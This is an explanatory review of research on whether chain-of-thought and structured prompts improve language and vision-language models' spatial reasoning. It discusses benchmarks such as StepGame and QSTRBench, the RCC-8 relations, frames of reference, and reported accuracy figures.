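# Chain-of-thought and structured prompting for spatial reasoning in AI models

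## What counts as spatial reasoning, and which prompts are being compared?

Spatial reasoning means working out how things are positioned relative to one another, such as which object is to the left of another, what is inside what, or which of two chairs is nearer the door. Researchers test it in large language models, which read and write text, and in vision-language models (VLMs), which take images as well as text and answer in text. The wording of the prompt, the text a user sends, can change the answer. Since 2022, the best-known change of wording has been chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting, which instructs the model to reason in writing before answering. Findings differ, often sharply, on whether CoT prompting makes answers about space more accurate, and on whether a more structured prompt does better.

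Take a small scene. An open laptop stands in the middle of a desk, its screen towards the chair. Someone in the chair sees a mug to the left of the laptop and a lamp to the right of it. A researcher who wants a direct answer, with no reasoning before it, could write:

> Seen from the chair, the mug is to the left of the laptop and the lamp is to the right of the laptop. Seen from the chair, is the mug to the left or to the right of the lamp? Answer with one word and nothing else.

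The chain-of-thought version changes only the ending:

> Seen from the chair, the mug is to the left of the laptop and the lamp is to the right of the laptop. Seen from the chair, is the mug to the left or to the right of the lamp? Let's think step by step. Finish with one word, left or right.

In a structured prompt (some authors write "scaffolded") the researcher also fixes the intermediate steps, or their format:

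> Seen from the chair, the mug is to the left of the laptop and the lamp is to the right of the laptop. Seen from the chair, is the mug to the left or to the right of the lamp? First list the objects. Then write each relation on its own line as "object, relation, object". Then write the objects in order from left to right. Read the answer off that order and finish with one word, left or right.

Studies of prompting use the direct-answer prompt as a baseline and measure how much more often a model is right with another prompt. A chain-of-thought prompt lets the model reason in any form, so the model may well produce a list much like the one a structured prompt requires. Two structures are common in this literature. A scene graph is a list of the objects in a scene, their attributes and the relations between them. A cognitive map is a rough top-down layout that the model writes as grid positions,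 such as the mug in column 2, the laptop in column 5 and the lamp in column 8.

### Families of relations

"Left of" is one spatial relation among many, and the many fall into families that make different demands.

| Family | On the desk | Does the viewpoint matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Topological | a pen inside the mug; the mug touching the desk; a sheet of paper overlapping the keyboard | No |
| Directional | the mug left of the laptop; the shelf above the lamp; the desk north of the door | For left and right, yes |
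| Depth | the mug in front of the lamp, or behind it | Yes, and a reference object with a front of its own, such as the laptop, allows a second reading |
| Distance | the mug nearer to the laptop than the lamp is; the mug 30 cm from the laptop | Only for distances from the viewer |
| Orientation | the laptop facing the chair; the keyboard parallel to the edge of the desk | No, but one has to know which side is the front |

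Topological relations make finer distinctions than everyday words do. *SpaRC and SpaRP* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, 2024) uses eight of them, from a formal system called the region connection calculus. Two regions can be separate, touch from outside, partly overlap or coincide. One can also lie inside the other, either touching its edge or clear of it, and each of these two cases has an inverse in which the regions swap roles. A sticker in the middle of a laptop's lid and a sticker flush with the lid's edge are both "inside" in plain English, but in the calculus they have different relations to the lid.

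Depth has its own row because a photograph shows left/right and above/below as positions in the image, while nearer and farther have to be inferred from cues such as size and overlap. Many studies still group depth with the directions. *Mind the Gap* (2025) divides relations into topological, projective and metric families, and its projective family includes left/right, above/below and front/behind. The labels can also mislead. *Visual Spatial Reasoning* (Liu, Emerson and Collier, 2022), a dataset of more than 10,000 image-caption pairs covering 66 relations, uses "directional" for words such as "toward", "along" and "away from". It puts "left of" under "projective", "at the left side of" under "adjacency", and "next to" in a leftover group. Two studies that each report a score for directional relations may therefore have tested quite different words.

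### When "left" changes its answer

Whether a mug is to the left of a laptop depends on the frame of reference, the viewpoint from which one judges the relation. A person sitting at the laptop might see the mug on the left. The laptop's front faces that person, so from the laptop's viewpoint the mug is on the right. If the person is facing north, the mug is also west of the laptop, and it is still west for a colleague across the desk, who sees it on the right.

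Liu and colleagues take their names for these frames from the linguist Stephen Levinson, who studied more than forty languages. A relative frame is centred on a viewer, an intrinsic frame uses an object's own sides, and an absolute frame uses fixed directions such as north. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text? (2026)* describes the same kitchen cup in all three frames: to the speaker's left, in front of the toaster, and to the north.

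English speakers mostly default to their own viewpoint, but spatial descriptions can still be ambiguous. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?*, illustrate this with a picture of a ball, a car and a woman. The ball is behind the car from the camera's viewpoint, to the left of it from the woman's, and to the right of it from the car's. Their test therefore uses several wordings, one that leaves the viewpoint open and others that begin with a phrase such as "From the camera's viewpoint". Languages also differ in how they treat objects with no front, such as a ball. English speakers treat the near side of a ball as its front, whereas Hausa speakers treat the far side as its front, as if the ball faced the same way they do.

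The choice of frame also affects scoring. For *Visual Spatial Reasoning*, annotators marked a caption true if it held in either the relative or the intrinsic frame. In one photograph, a potted plant is to the left of a bench from the viewer's position but to the right of it from the bench's own orientation, so "at the right side" counts as true. A model that always judged from the camera's viewpoint would get this item wrong, but judging that way would not lower its score on a test whose prompts specified that viewpoint.

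### Words and pictures

A text description of the desk gives the model the premises, that the mug is left of the laptop and the lamp is right of it, so the model only has to combine them. With a photograph, the model must find the mug and the lamp and get their positions right. After that, there is hardly anything left to reason about, since both objects are in plain view.

In their survey *Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2025) sort tasks into four levels: direct perception, single-step inference, multi-step chaining, and problems that mix several kinds of reasoning. On that scale, the desk described in words requires multi-step chaining, while the desk shown in a photograph requires a single step. The description therefore gives a model more to work through when it is told to reason step by step. With the photograph, a perceptual error can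 carry through to the answer even if the reasoning is sound, as when a model mistakes the lamp for a second mug.

Researchers sometimes replace pictures with text to find out whether a model fails at seeing a scene or at reasoning about it. *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses over 3,800 questions about scenes from streets, rooms and robot workspaces, rewritten as text descriptions with distances and angles.

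Text poses an easily overlooked difficulty of its own, because a description usually states spatial relations without giving the rules for combining them. Rizvi and colleagues give an example in which A is left of B and B is above C. Under the rules of StepGame, a text benchmark, A is to the left of C and above it. Under the rules of SpartUN, another benchmark, no direction between A and C follows. StepGame treats objects as points and each statement as complete, so "left" means left and level. SpartUN treats objects as having size and each statement as possibly partial, so A could be to the left of B and also far below it. Both conclusions are valid under their own rules, and a model that applies one set of rules would fail a test based on the other.

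### Organising and adding

Liu, Xue and colleagues group chain-of-thought variants, scene graphs and prompts with images together as scaffolds that guide a model without altering it. To judge the evidence, it is better to split that group by where the intermediate material comes from.

A prompt that asks the model to list the spatial relations itself only organises what the model has taken from the description or the image. The list may keep facts in view or make the model attend to an object it would otherwise have skipped. A prompt adds information if the researcher draws numbered marks on the photograph, or runs a separate measuring program and pastes in the result, for example that the mug's centre is 20 cm from the left edge of the desk and the lamp's is 90 cm. With those measurements, the model only has to compare two numbers, so part of any gain in accuracy comes from the measuring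 program.

Some cases are easy to misclassify. Coordinates that the model writes down from a photograph belong with organising, because they are its own estimates, even though they resemble measurements. The phrase "seen from the chair" adds information, although it looks like mere wording, because it settles the frame of reference. Worked examples about other desks are somewhere in between, since they show a method and a format but contain no facts about this desk.

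### Reading the scores

Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. It means little without the chance level, which is the average accuracy of blind guessing. Chance is 50% with two options and 25% with four. Tests that mix these formats have a chance level in between, such as 27.3% for the test in Guo and colleagues.

Chance is a weak baseline, however, because a model can do much better by always giving the same answer if the correct answers are unevenly distributed. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning? (2026)* therefore also reports the score for always giving the most common correct answer. One of its yes/no tasks asks whether an object made of blocks has a column above a certain height. Always giving the most common answer scores 77% on that task, so a score of 75% is no evidence that a model used the picture. Scores far below chance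 on left/right questions suggest that the model perceives the scene well but judges it from the opposite viewpoint.

A percentage point is a unit for the difference between two accuracies. A rise from 60% to 63% is a gain of 3 percentage points but a 5% increase in correct answers, and careless reports switch between the two. Detecting small gains requires many questions. An accuracy near 60% measured on 100 questions has a standard error of about 5 points, so a 3-point gain on a test of that size could easily be luck.

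### Where chain-of-thought prompting came from

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested models that have long been superseded, but its results set the expectations for later work. The prompts contained a handful of worked examples, eight for most of the arithmetic tests, each with its reasoning written out. The accuracy of the largest models more than doubled on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Small models got worse, producing fluent but illogical chains, and the gains on one-step problems were tiny or negative. The improvement vanished when the model wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning, which suggests that extra length alone did not help. It also vanished when the reasoning came after the answer.

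Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, then dropped the worked examples. They added "Let's think step by step" before the answer, let the model write out its reasoning, and used a second prompt to extract the final answer. With one GPT-3 model, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. Accuracy on commonsense questions did not improve.

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) reviewed 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompts with direct answers, in 1,218 experiments. Chain-of-thought raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On other tasks, accuracy rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%. Their own experiments, with 14 models on 20 datasets, showed a similar pattern. Written steps helped mainly with carrying out a calculation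 once the model had a plan.

Spatial questions don't fit neatly on either side of that divide. Sprague and colleagues note that a navigation task, though labeled spatial, amounts to counting steps. Someone who had read only the review would expect reasoning to help more with the desk described in words, which comes with a chain of stated premises, than with the desk in a photograph.

Two later findings make the review's averages harder to interpret. First, newer models often reason without being told to, and *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) found that a plain step-by-step prompt brought only marginal gains to models already optimised for reasoning. Second, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that 16 of 20 published comparisons did nothing to prevent the model from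 reasoning in the direct-answer condition. In their own tests of 29 open-weight models, an instruction to leave out the working often failed, and about one reply in three was still long.

So Ariel and colleagues also forced a direct answer by writing its opening into the model's reply and cutting the model off after 16 tokens, or a few words. On competition mathematics, the commercial model Qwen4-Max gained 2.7 points from chain-of-thought over the answers it gave when asked to answer directly, and 16.0 points over the forced answers. In about one in five pairs of models, switching baselines reversed which model gained more. Their benchmarks covered mathematics, logic and language, with no pictures, but the same problem applies to any study with a direct-answer condition. If a spatial study finds no gain from step-by-step reasoning, the model may have been reasoning in the direct-answer condition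 too.

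## Does step-by-step reasoning help when the scene is described in words?

Step-by-step prompting ought to help most with scenes described in words, because the model has to combine several stated facts. StepGame, a 2022 benchmark, tests this skill in isolation. Each puzzle is a short story that gives the relative positions of lettered objects, followed by a question about two objects connected by a chain of up to ten relations. There are nine possible answers (left, right, above, below, the four diagonals and overlap), so random guessing scores about 11%. Some stories also include distracting sentences that aren't needed for the answer.

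### A puzzle worked with coordinates

A three-sentence story might say that A is to the upper left of B, B is to the left of C, and C is below D. The question is where A lies relative to D, though no sentence mentions both. One way to answer it is to put D at the origin of a grid and work backwards through the story.

| Sentence | Move | Position |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | D is at (0, 0) |
| C is below D | one step down from D | C is at (0, −1) |
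| B is to the left of C | one step left from C | B is at (−1, −1) |
| A is to the upper left of B | one step left and one step up from B | A is at (−2, 0) |

A ends up two squares to the left of D and level with it, so the answer is "left".

This works only because of a rule that the story leaves out. In StepGame, every relation means exactly one unit step, and a diagonal means one step along each axis. If C were two steps below D instead of one, A would be at (−2, −1) and the answer would be "lower left". Someone reading the same sentences as ordinary English could not tell whether A is above, below or level with D.

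StepGame treats objects as points, statements as complete and distances as fixed, while SpartUN leaves distances unspecified. Rizvi and colleagues built two versions in between. One changes StepGame only by leaving distances unspecified, and the other also gives the objects size. When distances are unspecified, a step up may not cancel a step down, so the answer to the puzzle above still includes "left", but A's height relative to D can't be determined. The 2024 models they tested scored poorly under all four sets of rules.

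### A chain with coordinates in it

Li, Hogg and Cohn (2024), in *Advancing Spatial Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had to correct errors in the StepGame benchmark before they could measure much with it. Its sentences come from 214 templates written by crowdworkers, and 14 of those did not match their labels. For example, one template for "the first object is to the right of the second" actually put the second object on the right. Longer stories use more templates, so they were more likely to contain an error. Among stories without distractors, 7.6% of those with one relation contained a faulty sentence, compared with 54.3% of those with ten. Earlier studies had found that accuracy falls as the number of relations grows, and faulty labels probably explain part of that drop.

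Li and colleagues used the corrected dataset to test how well models read individual sentences, separately from how well they combine them. GPT-3's Davinci version misread only 2 of 200 single sentences, and GPT-3.5 Turbo misread 8. When Davinci's readings were passed to a small logic program that adds up the steps, the combined system made 2 errors in 1,000 stories. When simple template matching replaced the language model, the program made no errors. So these models could read the sentences but were bad at combining them, which an ordinary program could do.

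Plain chain-of-thought prompting had not closed that gap. Yang, Ishay and Lee found in 2023 that it did not reliably raise accuracy on StepGame and could lower it on long stories. Their worked examples, which Li and colleagues reprint, list the links from one object to the next and then give the answer without showing how four relations combine into one.

Li and colleagues wrote a chain that supplies the missing arithmetic. At each link, the model writes three kinds of "thought": it finds an unused sentence that mentions the current object, restates it as a simple relation, and calculates the next object's coordinates. If the last sentence of the puzzle above were "C is at D's 6 o'clock", the model would start from D, pick out that sentence, restate it as "C is below D", and calculate C's position as (0, 0) + (0, −1) = (0, −1). Then it would search for a sentence about C.

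They compared this chain with a plain prompt whose five solved examples gave only the answers. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and the average covers stories of two to ten relations.

| Model | Plain prompt, average | Three-thought chain, average | Plain prompt, ten relations | Three-thought chain, ten relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28.7 | 30.2 | 20 | 24 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 26.0 | 44.3 | 22 | 32 |
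| GPT-4 | 41.1 | 79.4 | 25 | 65 |

GPT-4 answered only 20 questions at each length, so one question changes the score for that length by 5 points. But its average covers 180 questions, and a 38-point gain on that many is not luck. Turbo's 1.5-point gain could well be luck.

Another method, based on the "tree of thoughts" technique, made the search for links a separate step. The model proposed ways of extending the chain, rated each as sure, likely or impossible to reach the target, and kept the best three. This stops it from following a distractor into a dead end. With this search, GPT-4 averaged 90% on stories of three to ten relations, against 79% with the chain of thought alone. GPT-4 also did the search for the two weaker models. Turbo still averaged only 34%, which suggests that it struggled more with the mapping and arithmetic than with the search.

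The prompt for the three-thought chain also includes the unit-step rule and the offset for each relation, while the plain prompt includes neither. Some of GPT-4's gain may therefore come from the rule rather than the written steps, although a model could in principle infer the rule from the solved examples.

### Symbols, drawings and warm-up questions

Other researchers in the same period tried different ways of structuring prompts for scenes described in text. Their results are now of historical interest because the models have long been superseded, but newer studies keep reusing the designs.

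Chain-of-Symbol prompting shortens the reasoning chain. In *Chain-of-Symbol Prompting for Spatial Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2023) had a model write worked examples in words, corrected them by hand, and then removed everything but the objects and a symbol for each relation. In their Brick World task, the model must list, in order, the bricks to lift to reach a particular one. The symbolic version replaces a description of every brick with something like "C/B/A", where the slash means "on top of".

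In Hu and colleagues' headline result, a prompt that used symbols raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy by 60.8 points, from 31.8% to 92.6%, on stacks whose letters are out of order. That gain reflects both the symbols and the worked examples, because the symbol prompt contained five examples and the "think step by step" prompt that scored 31.8% had none. With the same five examples in words, the model scored 75.1%, so the symbols added 17.5 points. The symbols also shortened the worked steps from 407 tokens to 139. The choice of symbol hardly mattered, but accuracy dropped sharply when Hu and colleagues removed the symbols.

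The advantage of symbols over words shrank on harder material. When the bricks also stood in front of one another and the letters were out of order, symbols scored 23.5% and words 21.8%. On SpartUN, which has many more kinds of relation, the gap was 2.3 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 2.8 with GPT-4. The smaller Llama 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, often did no better with symbols than with words. Hu and colleagues did not test direct answers, because the models wrote out their steps unasked and did worse when told not to.

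The Visualization-of-Thought prompt is a single sentence, "Visualize the state after each reasoning step." GPT-4 responds by typing a small grid of characters and updating it as it goes. *Mind's Eye of LLMs* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2024) compared this prompt with "Let's think step by step" on several tasks. When the model chose which of two orientations of a puzzle piece fits a gap, accuracy rose from 54.2%, barely above guessing, to 63.9%. When it picked the next move on a map made of emoji, accuracy rose from 48.6% to 55.3%. A third task, a walk around a 3-by-3 map of landmarks, described the scene purely in words. Accuracy there rose from 54.0% to 59.0% on 200 questions, a difference that chance could explain.

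In a more informative control condition on the same task, Wu and colleagues told GPT-4 not to draw anything, and its accuracy fell to 35.5%. GPT-4 often drew grids under the ordinary chain-of-thought prompt too, so the baseline already included some of the treatment. The order of drawing and answering also matters. In one example, when they removed the word "reasoning" from the prompt, GPT-4 gave a wrong answer before drawing its grid.

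Only about a quarter of GPT-4's final grids matched the true state in the emoji-map and puzzle-piece tasks, but when the grid was right, it answered correctly 65% of the time on the maps and 77% on the puzzle pieces. Drawing did not help on a ring of twelve places, where the model can simply add and subtract clockwise steps. GPT-4 scored 49.5% with drawings and 52.5% without. Weaker models sometimes did worse with drawings, as when GPT-3.5 fell from 17.4% to 13.1% on the next-move task.

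*Exploring and Improving the Spatial Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Sharma, 2023) tests Spatial Prefix-Prompting, in which the model answers an easy related question, such as which direction an object is moving in, before the main one. On 510 questions from SpartQA, a text benchmark about arrangements of blocks, Llama 2 7B scored 32% with direct answers, 36% with chain-of-thought and 41% with Spatial Prefix-Prompting. Compared with chain-of-thought, Spatial Prefix-Prompting scored higher on questions asking which relation holds (42% against 21%) but lower on yes/no questions (40% against 48%).

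Sharma also asked GPT-4 to label robot-arm movements as lifting, rotating or sliding, using only lists of 3D coordinates. Chain-of-thought prompting scored 37%, while solved examples without reasoning scored 63%. In its written reasoning, GPT-4 sometimes mistook noise for meaningful movement, for instance reading a slight dip in height during a slide as a sign of lifting. The test had only 30 recordings, so each one accounts for more than 3 percentage points.

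### What the scaffolds add to newer models

The most useful recent test is in *Spatial Reasoning via Modality Switching Between Language and Symbolic Representations* (Rajpal, Premsri and Kordjamshidi, 2026), which ran StepGame on Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3-32B with reasoning on, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning off. The first two models answered 5,000 questions each and GPT-5.1 answered 1,250, spread evenly over stories of one to ten relations.

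Each model worked from the story alone, from a bare list of the relations it had extracted from the story, or with Li and colleagues' combination of tree search and coordinate chain. In two further conditions, ordinary software used the extracted relations to calculate coordinates for the objects or lay them out on a grid, and the model answered from the result. The coordinate and grid rows below are for versions that include only the objects needed to answer the question. Figures are overall accuracy in per cent.

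| What the model works with | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | GPT-5.1, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story alone | 44.7 | 67.0 | 74.3 |
| List of relations | 42.1 | 60.6 | 64.5 |
| Tree search and coordinate chain | 78.8 | 68.0 | 86.0 |
| Coordinates from software | 82.3 | 81.6 | 87.2 |
| Grid from software | 86.7 | 84.1 | 88.1 |

The 2024 prompt still added 34 points for Llama and 12 for GPT-5.1, but only 1 for Qwen, which was already reasoning at length. Qwen had room to improve, since its accuracy from the story alone fell from 94% with one relation to 50% with ten. Neither its long reasoning nor a prompt asking for more structured reasoning fixed this old weakness.

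Listing the relations first made all three models perform worse. A list restates the facts more tidily, but the model still has to add them up. Because the list replaced the story, the model also could not go back and catch a relation it had extracted wrongly. The methods that helped all gave the objects positions.

The grid raised Llama's score by 42 points over the story alone, and Qwen's by 17. But the software combines the relations here and builds the unit-step rule into every position, so the model only has to read the answer off the layout. This is closer to the logic program that solved StepGame outright than to a prompt, and it is weak evidence about grids that a model draws itself. The method's weak point is extracting the relations from the story. With a single relation, GPT-5.1 scored 99% from the story but 92% from the grid, because a misread sentence puts an object in the wrong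 place. With ten relations, it scored 58% from the story and 84% from the grid.

The two routes also fail on partly different puzzles. On a sample of 1,000, Qwen scored 63.6% from the story and 84.0% from the grid, but at least one of the two answers was right 91.2% of the time. Rajpal and colleagues built a rule that uses the grid when a puzzle looks complex or the model's text answer looks unreliable. The rule scored 84.4%, a gain of 0.4 points over always using the grid, out of a possible 7.2.

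The gains were smaller on texts that don't look like StepGame. On SpartUN, whose stories also use formal relations between regions, Llama rose from 55.8% to 59.6% with Chain-of-Symbol and 60.2% with the full grid. GPT-5.1 rose from 70.0% to 71.2% with symbols and 71.7% with the cut-down grid, but on 565 questions, gains that small could be due to chance. The third benchmark, ReSQ, has descriptions written by people and never needs more than two relations. Qwen's accuracy on it rose from 80.3% to 85.3% when GPT-5.1 built the grids. With grids Qwen built itself, it scored 79.8%, slightly worse than with no grid.

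None of this evidence, including the StepGame results, covers a leading commercial model with its reasoning turned on. Qwen's result is the closest indication of how such a model might perform.

*Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* (2026) reports that a small model scored 14.2% on StepGame before any extra training, hardly better than guessing. Training on single-relation sentences left the score between 12.7% and 14.9%. Training on a table of how pairs of relations combine raised it to 18.4%, still far too low to be useful. Larger models have responded better to training. Rizvi and colleagues used a symbolic solver to generate correct chains of steps for their four rule sets, put the steps into words, and fine-tuned Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters on them. F1 scores, which account for both missed and wrongly added relations,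 rose by 7 to 32 points.

### Descriptions that are not puzzles

*SpatialText* (Jiang, Qin and Li, 2026) argues that puzzles like StepGame are too simple to show whether a model can picture a space, because a model can solve them by following links from letter to letter on a flat grid. Its benchmark combines people's descriptions of photographed rooms with program-generated scenes. Half of the generated scenes deliberately omit facts, so the right answer can be that there isn't enough information. The models tested did well at retrieving stated facts and working with compass directions, but failed badly when a question required left and right from a particular position in the room. The study did not compare prompts with and without written steps, so its result is not evidence against chain-of-thought. But the three-thought chain assumes a single frame of reference for the whole story and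 has no step for turning to face another direction.

Guo and colleagues described scenes in text with distances and angles, and compared the same models with their built-in thinking mode on and off. The models learned this way of reasoning in training, so the comparison is not quite a prompting experiment. With thinking on, DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose from 37.1% to 43.7% and the small Qwen3-4B's from 34.7% to 42.3%, while InternVL3.5-4B's fell from 40.0% to 39.0%. People scored 74.4%.

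DeepSeek gained 6.7 points overall, but the change varied widely by question type. Accuracy rose from 21.5% to 63.0% on questions about whether objects stay consistent from one view to another. It rose from 33.1% to 47.3% on questions that require judging a scene from someone else's position, so reasoning seems to help with the kind of task on which Jiang and colleagues saw models fail. Accuracy on distance and depth questions did not change. On questions about how a hand meets an object, it fell from 29.5% to 13.3%, roughly half of what guessing would give, which suggests that the longer reasoning repeatedly led the model to the same wrong interpretation.

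## Which formal spatial relations do models still confuse when the rules are given?

A model can fail a text puzzle because it misreads a sentence, assumes the wrong rules or combines the facts badly. StepGame leaves its unit-step rule unstated, which makes these causes hard to tell apart. A formal spatial calculus is a small set of precisely defined relations, exactly one of which holds between any two objects. It makes the causes easier to separate because the definitions fit into a prompt and ordinary software can work out the right answer to every question.

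### Eight relations and three questions

Rizvi and colleagues used the eight topological relations of RCC-8, a version of the region connection calculus. Each relation has an example in geography.

| Symbol | First region relative to second | Example |
|---|---|---|
| DC (disconnected) | separate | Portugal, Poland |
| EC (externally connected) | touches it but shares no area | Portugal, Spain |
| PO (partially overlapping) | shares some area, and neither contains the other | the Pyrenees, Spain |
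| EQ (equal) | covers exactly the same area | Berlin the city, Berlin the German state |
| TPP (tangential proper part) | inside, touching the edge | Catalonia, Spain |
| NTPP (non-tangential proper part) | inside, clear of the edge | the Madrid region, Spain |
| TPPi (inverse of TPP) | contains it, edges touching | Spain, Catalonia |
| NTPPi (inverse of NTPP) | contains it, edges apart | Spain, the Madrid region |

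Researchers usually test a calculus with three tasks. One is the converse question, which swaps the two regions. If Catalonia is TPP to Spain, then Spain is TPPi to Catalonia. DC, EC, PO and EQ are their own converses.

A composition question gives the relation of A to B and of B to C, and asks for the relation of A to C. Often several answers are possible. Suppose a field contains a pond that reaches the field's edge (TPPi), and the pond lies inside a nature reserve without touching the reserve's edge (NTPP). The field and the reserve both contain the pond, so they can't be separate or merely touch. The reserve also extends past the field's edge where the pond meets it, so the field can't contain the reserve or coincide with it. A correct answer therefore names all three remaining relations, PO, TPP and NTPP.

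The third task is to name a relation's conceptual neighbours, the relations that can come next as the regions move or change shape continuously. If two identical sheets of paper slide towards each other, they go from DC to EC, then PO, then EQ when one lies exactly on the other. They can't go directly from DC to PO because they have to touch first. The neighbours of PO are EC, TPP, TPPi and EQ.

### Near-perfect composition, poor neighbours

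*QSTRBench* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2026) is the broadest test of these tasks. It has 1,806 questions on nine calculi: RCC-8, a coarser and a finer version of it, an alternative description of the same eight relations, two calculi of direction and three of time. Cohn and Blackwell tested 32 models, but their counts are out of 33 because they ran GPT-5.2 twice, at default and at high reasoning effort.

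Each prompt defined every relation in words and fixed the format of the final line. Questions with several possible answers included a note that there might be more than one, and questions about neighbours included a definition of a neighbour. An answer counted as correct only if it listed exactly the right relations, so a blind guess at an RCC-8 composition has a 1 in 255 chance of being correct.

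The prompt neither requested step-by-step reasoning nor forbade it, so each model reasoned as much as its default settings allowed. GPT-5.1 wrote an average of 24 tokens per question and scored 22% on the whole benchmark. GPT-5 averaged 4,149 tokens and scored 90%, and GPT-5.2 averaged 1,845 and scored 89%. These are different models, so the comparison isn't controlled, but a gap that large suggests that the rules help a model little unless it works through them. Writing more doesn't guarantee a high score, since Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote more than any other model and scored 36%.

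Of the 33 entries on RCC-8, 25 got every converse right, but none got all 80 questions right. GPT-5 did best, with 74, 75 and 77 correct in three runs. Across those runs it got all 24 converse questions right, 191 of 192 compositions, and only 11 of 24 neighbour questions. Its only composition error was on the combination in the field-and-pond example. Cohn and Blackwell write that the answer left out TPPi, but they probably meant TPP, because TPPi would put the reserve inside the field, which is impossible.

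GPT-5 wrongly omitted or added EQ in 9 of its 13 neighbour errors. GPT-5.2 at high effort also had trouble with EQ. Asked for the neighbours of PO, it named EC, TPP and TPPi every time but never EQ, which partially overlapping regions reach when one moves to lie exactly on the other. The models may be recalling the wrong neighbour diagram, since the literature contains two. The diagram for the nine-intersection model uses a different measure of closeness and has no link between overlapping and equal. Nobody has tested this explanation.

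Models have become much better at composing relations. In *Can Large Language Models Reason About the Region Connection Calculus?*, Cohn and Blackwell (2024) asked six models for RCC-8 compositions without a chain-of-thought prompt, and the best got 34.9% of them fully right. The test omitted EQ, which is trivial to compose. An earlier test by Cohn alone, in 2023, covered only ChatGPT-4. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Reason about Spatial Relations?*, Gardelakos, Kyriakopoulos and colleagues (2025) also found that reasoning models did better on RCC-8, as did models given more context.

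QSTRBench's results are becoming dated, since the newest model it tests is from December 2025. The later GPT-5.4 scores 99% on Snorkel AI's *SnorkelSpatial*, a set of generated questions about a 2D grid world. But reasoning about grid positions differs from reasoning about touching and containing, so a high score on one doesn't show that a model can do the other.

### Why should TPPi be harder than TPP?

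In the 2024 test, models were biased against the inverse relations, and traces of that remain. GPT-5.2 at high effort named the neighbours of TPP correctly in all three runs, but those of TPPi in only one. It also reasoned for longer about some relations than others:

| Relation in the question | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|
| TPPi | 1,267 |
| TPP | 1,053 |
| DC | 686 |
| EQ | 132 |

TPPi is logically no harder than TPP, its inverse, because reading the chain backwards turns every composition question about TPPi into one about TPP, with the answer inverted too. Cohn and Blackwell suggest that TPPi may be intuitively harder, but any real difference has to come from the wording or from training, for instance because people say "the pond is in the field" more often than "the field contains the pond".

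The 214-token gap between TPPi and TPP could also easily be chance, because lengths varied so much from question to question (the standard deviations are about 900 tokens). The evidence of some asymmetry is firmer in RCC-5, a coarser calculus that ignores whether edges touch, where the containing relation took 496 tokens and its inverse took 304. Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily mean more mistakes, since GPT-5.2 made almost no composition errors with either relation.

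Some models got the relation labels wrong. o4-mini once answered "TPPPi", with three Ps, and Kimi K2 once answered "TTPi". Ten of the 33 entries sometimes didn't follow the answer format or named a relation that doesn't exist.

### Swapping the names

RCC-8 has been in textbooks and papers since the 1990s, so a model might recall its composition table rather than derive it. To test this, Cohn and Blackwell varied the prompt in several ways, but could afford to run the variants only on o1, a reasoning model from December 2024.

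With the definitions deleted and only the name RCC-8 left, o1 still scored 81%, so it could answer most questions from memory. Another test gave the definitions but removed the name and shuffled the labels, so that "PO" meant disconnected and "EC" meant equal. o1 scored 80%, far better than a model relying on remembered labels would have done. Replacing the labels with invented words such as "asharge" and "therine" also made little difference. So o1 could follow the definitions it was given, or at least recognise them under another name.

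The score fell to 53% when o1 got only invented labels and typed diagrams, without the relations' names or definitions in words. In the diagrams, X and Y mark space that one region occupies alone and B marks space they share, so XXBBYY is partial overlap and YBBY is NTPP. When the diagrams kept the familiar labels, o1 did about as well as usual, which suggests that it was relying on memory in that case. However, the diagrams are a flawed test because they show strips on a line, which obey different rules from regions on a plane. Two strips that both touch the end of a third must lie on opposite sides of it or start at the same point, so they can never partly overlap, whereas two countries bordering a third can claim some of the same land. A model that took the diagrams literally would therefore lose marks for sound reasoning.

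Wording also mattered in a comparison of RCC-8 with the nine-intersection model, which defines almost the same eight relations. It uses a grid of nine cells to record whether the interior, boundary and exterior of one region meet those of the other. Its converses and compositions match those of RCC-8 exactly. Yet only 9 of the 33 entries got all its converses right, against 25 for RCC-8, although finding a converse only means swapping the grid's rows and columns.

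RCC-22, the finest version of the region connection calculus in the benchmark, is probably the hardest to answer from memory. It splits DC and EC according to whether one region sits in a hollow of the other, as a ball sits in a bowl. Its neighbour diagram had never been published before. The best model, Grok 4, got 415 of 528 questions right, or 79%. GPT-5.2 at high effort always found the neighbours of TPP and TPPi, two relations that RCC-22 shares with RCC-8. It sometimes found the neighbours of a few other relations, but missed most of the rest every time.

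### Compass directions

Direction calculi have simpler rules, and the strongest models have nearly mastered them. In the cardinal direction calculus, "north" means due north, and "north-east" covers every direction between due north and due east. Thirty of the 33 entries got every converse right (the relation of y to x, given that of x to y), and GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got everything right. But four models failed to conclude that if x is north of y and y is north of z, then x is north of z.

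Kimi K2 wrote more when the answer was an in-between direction such as north-east. Cohn and Blackwell think this is because "north-east" combines two directions, which adds a step. A second direction calculus replaces compass names with numbered sectors, and only GPT-5.2 at high effort answered every question about it correctly.

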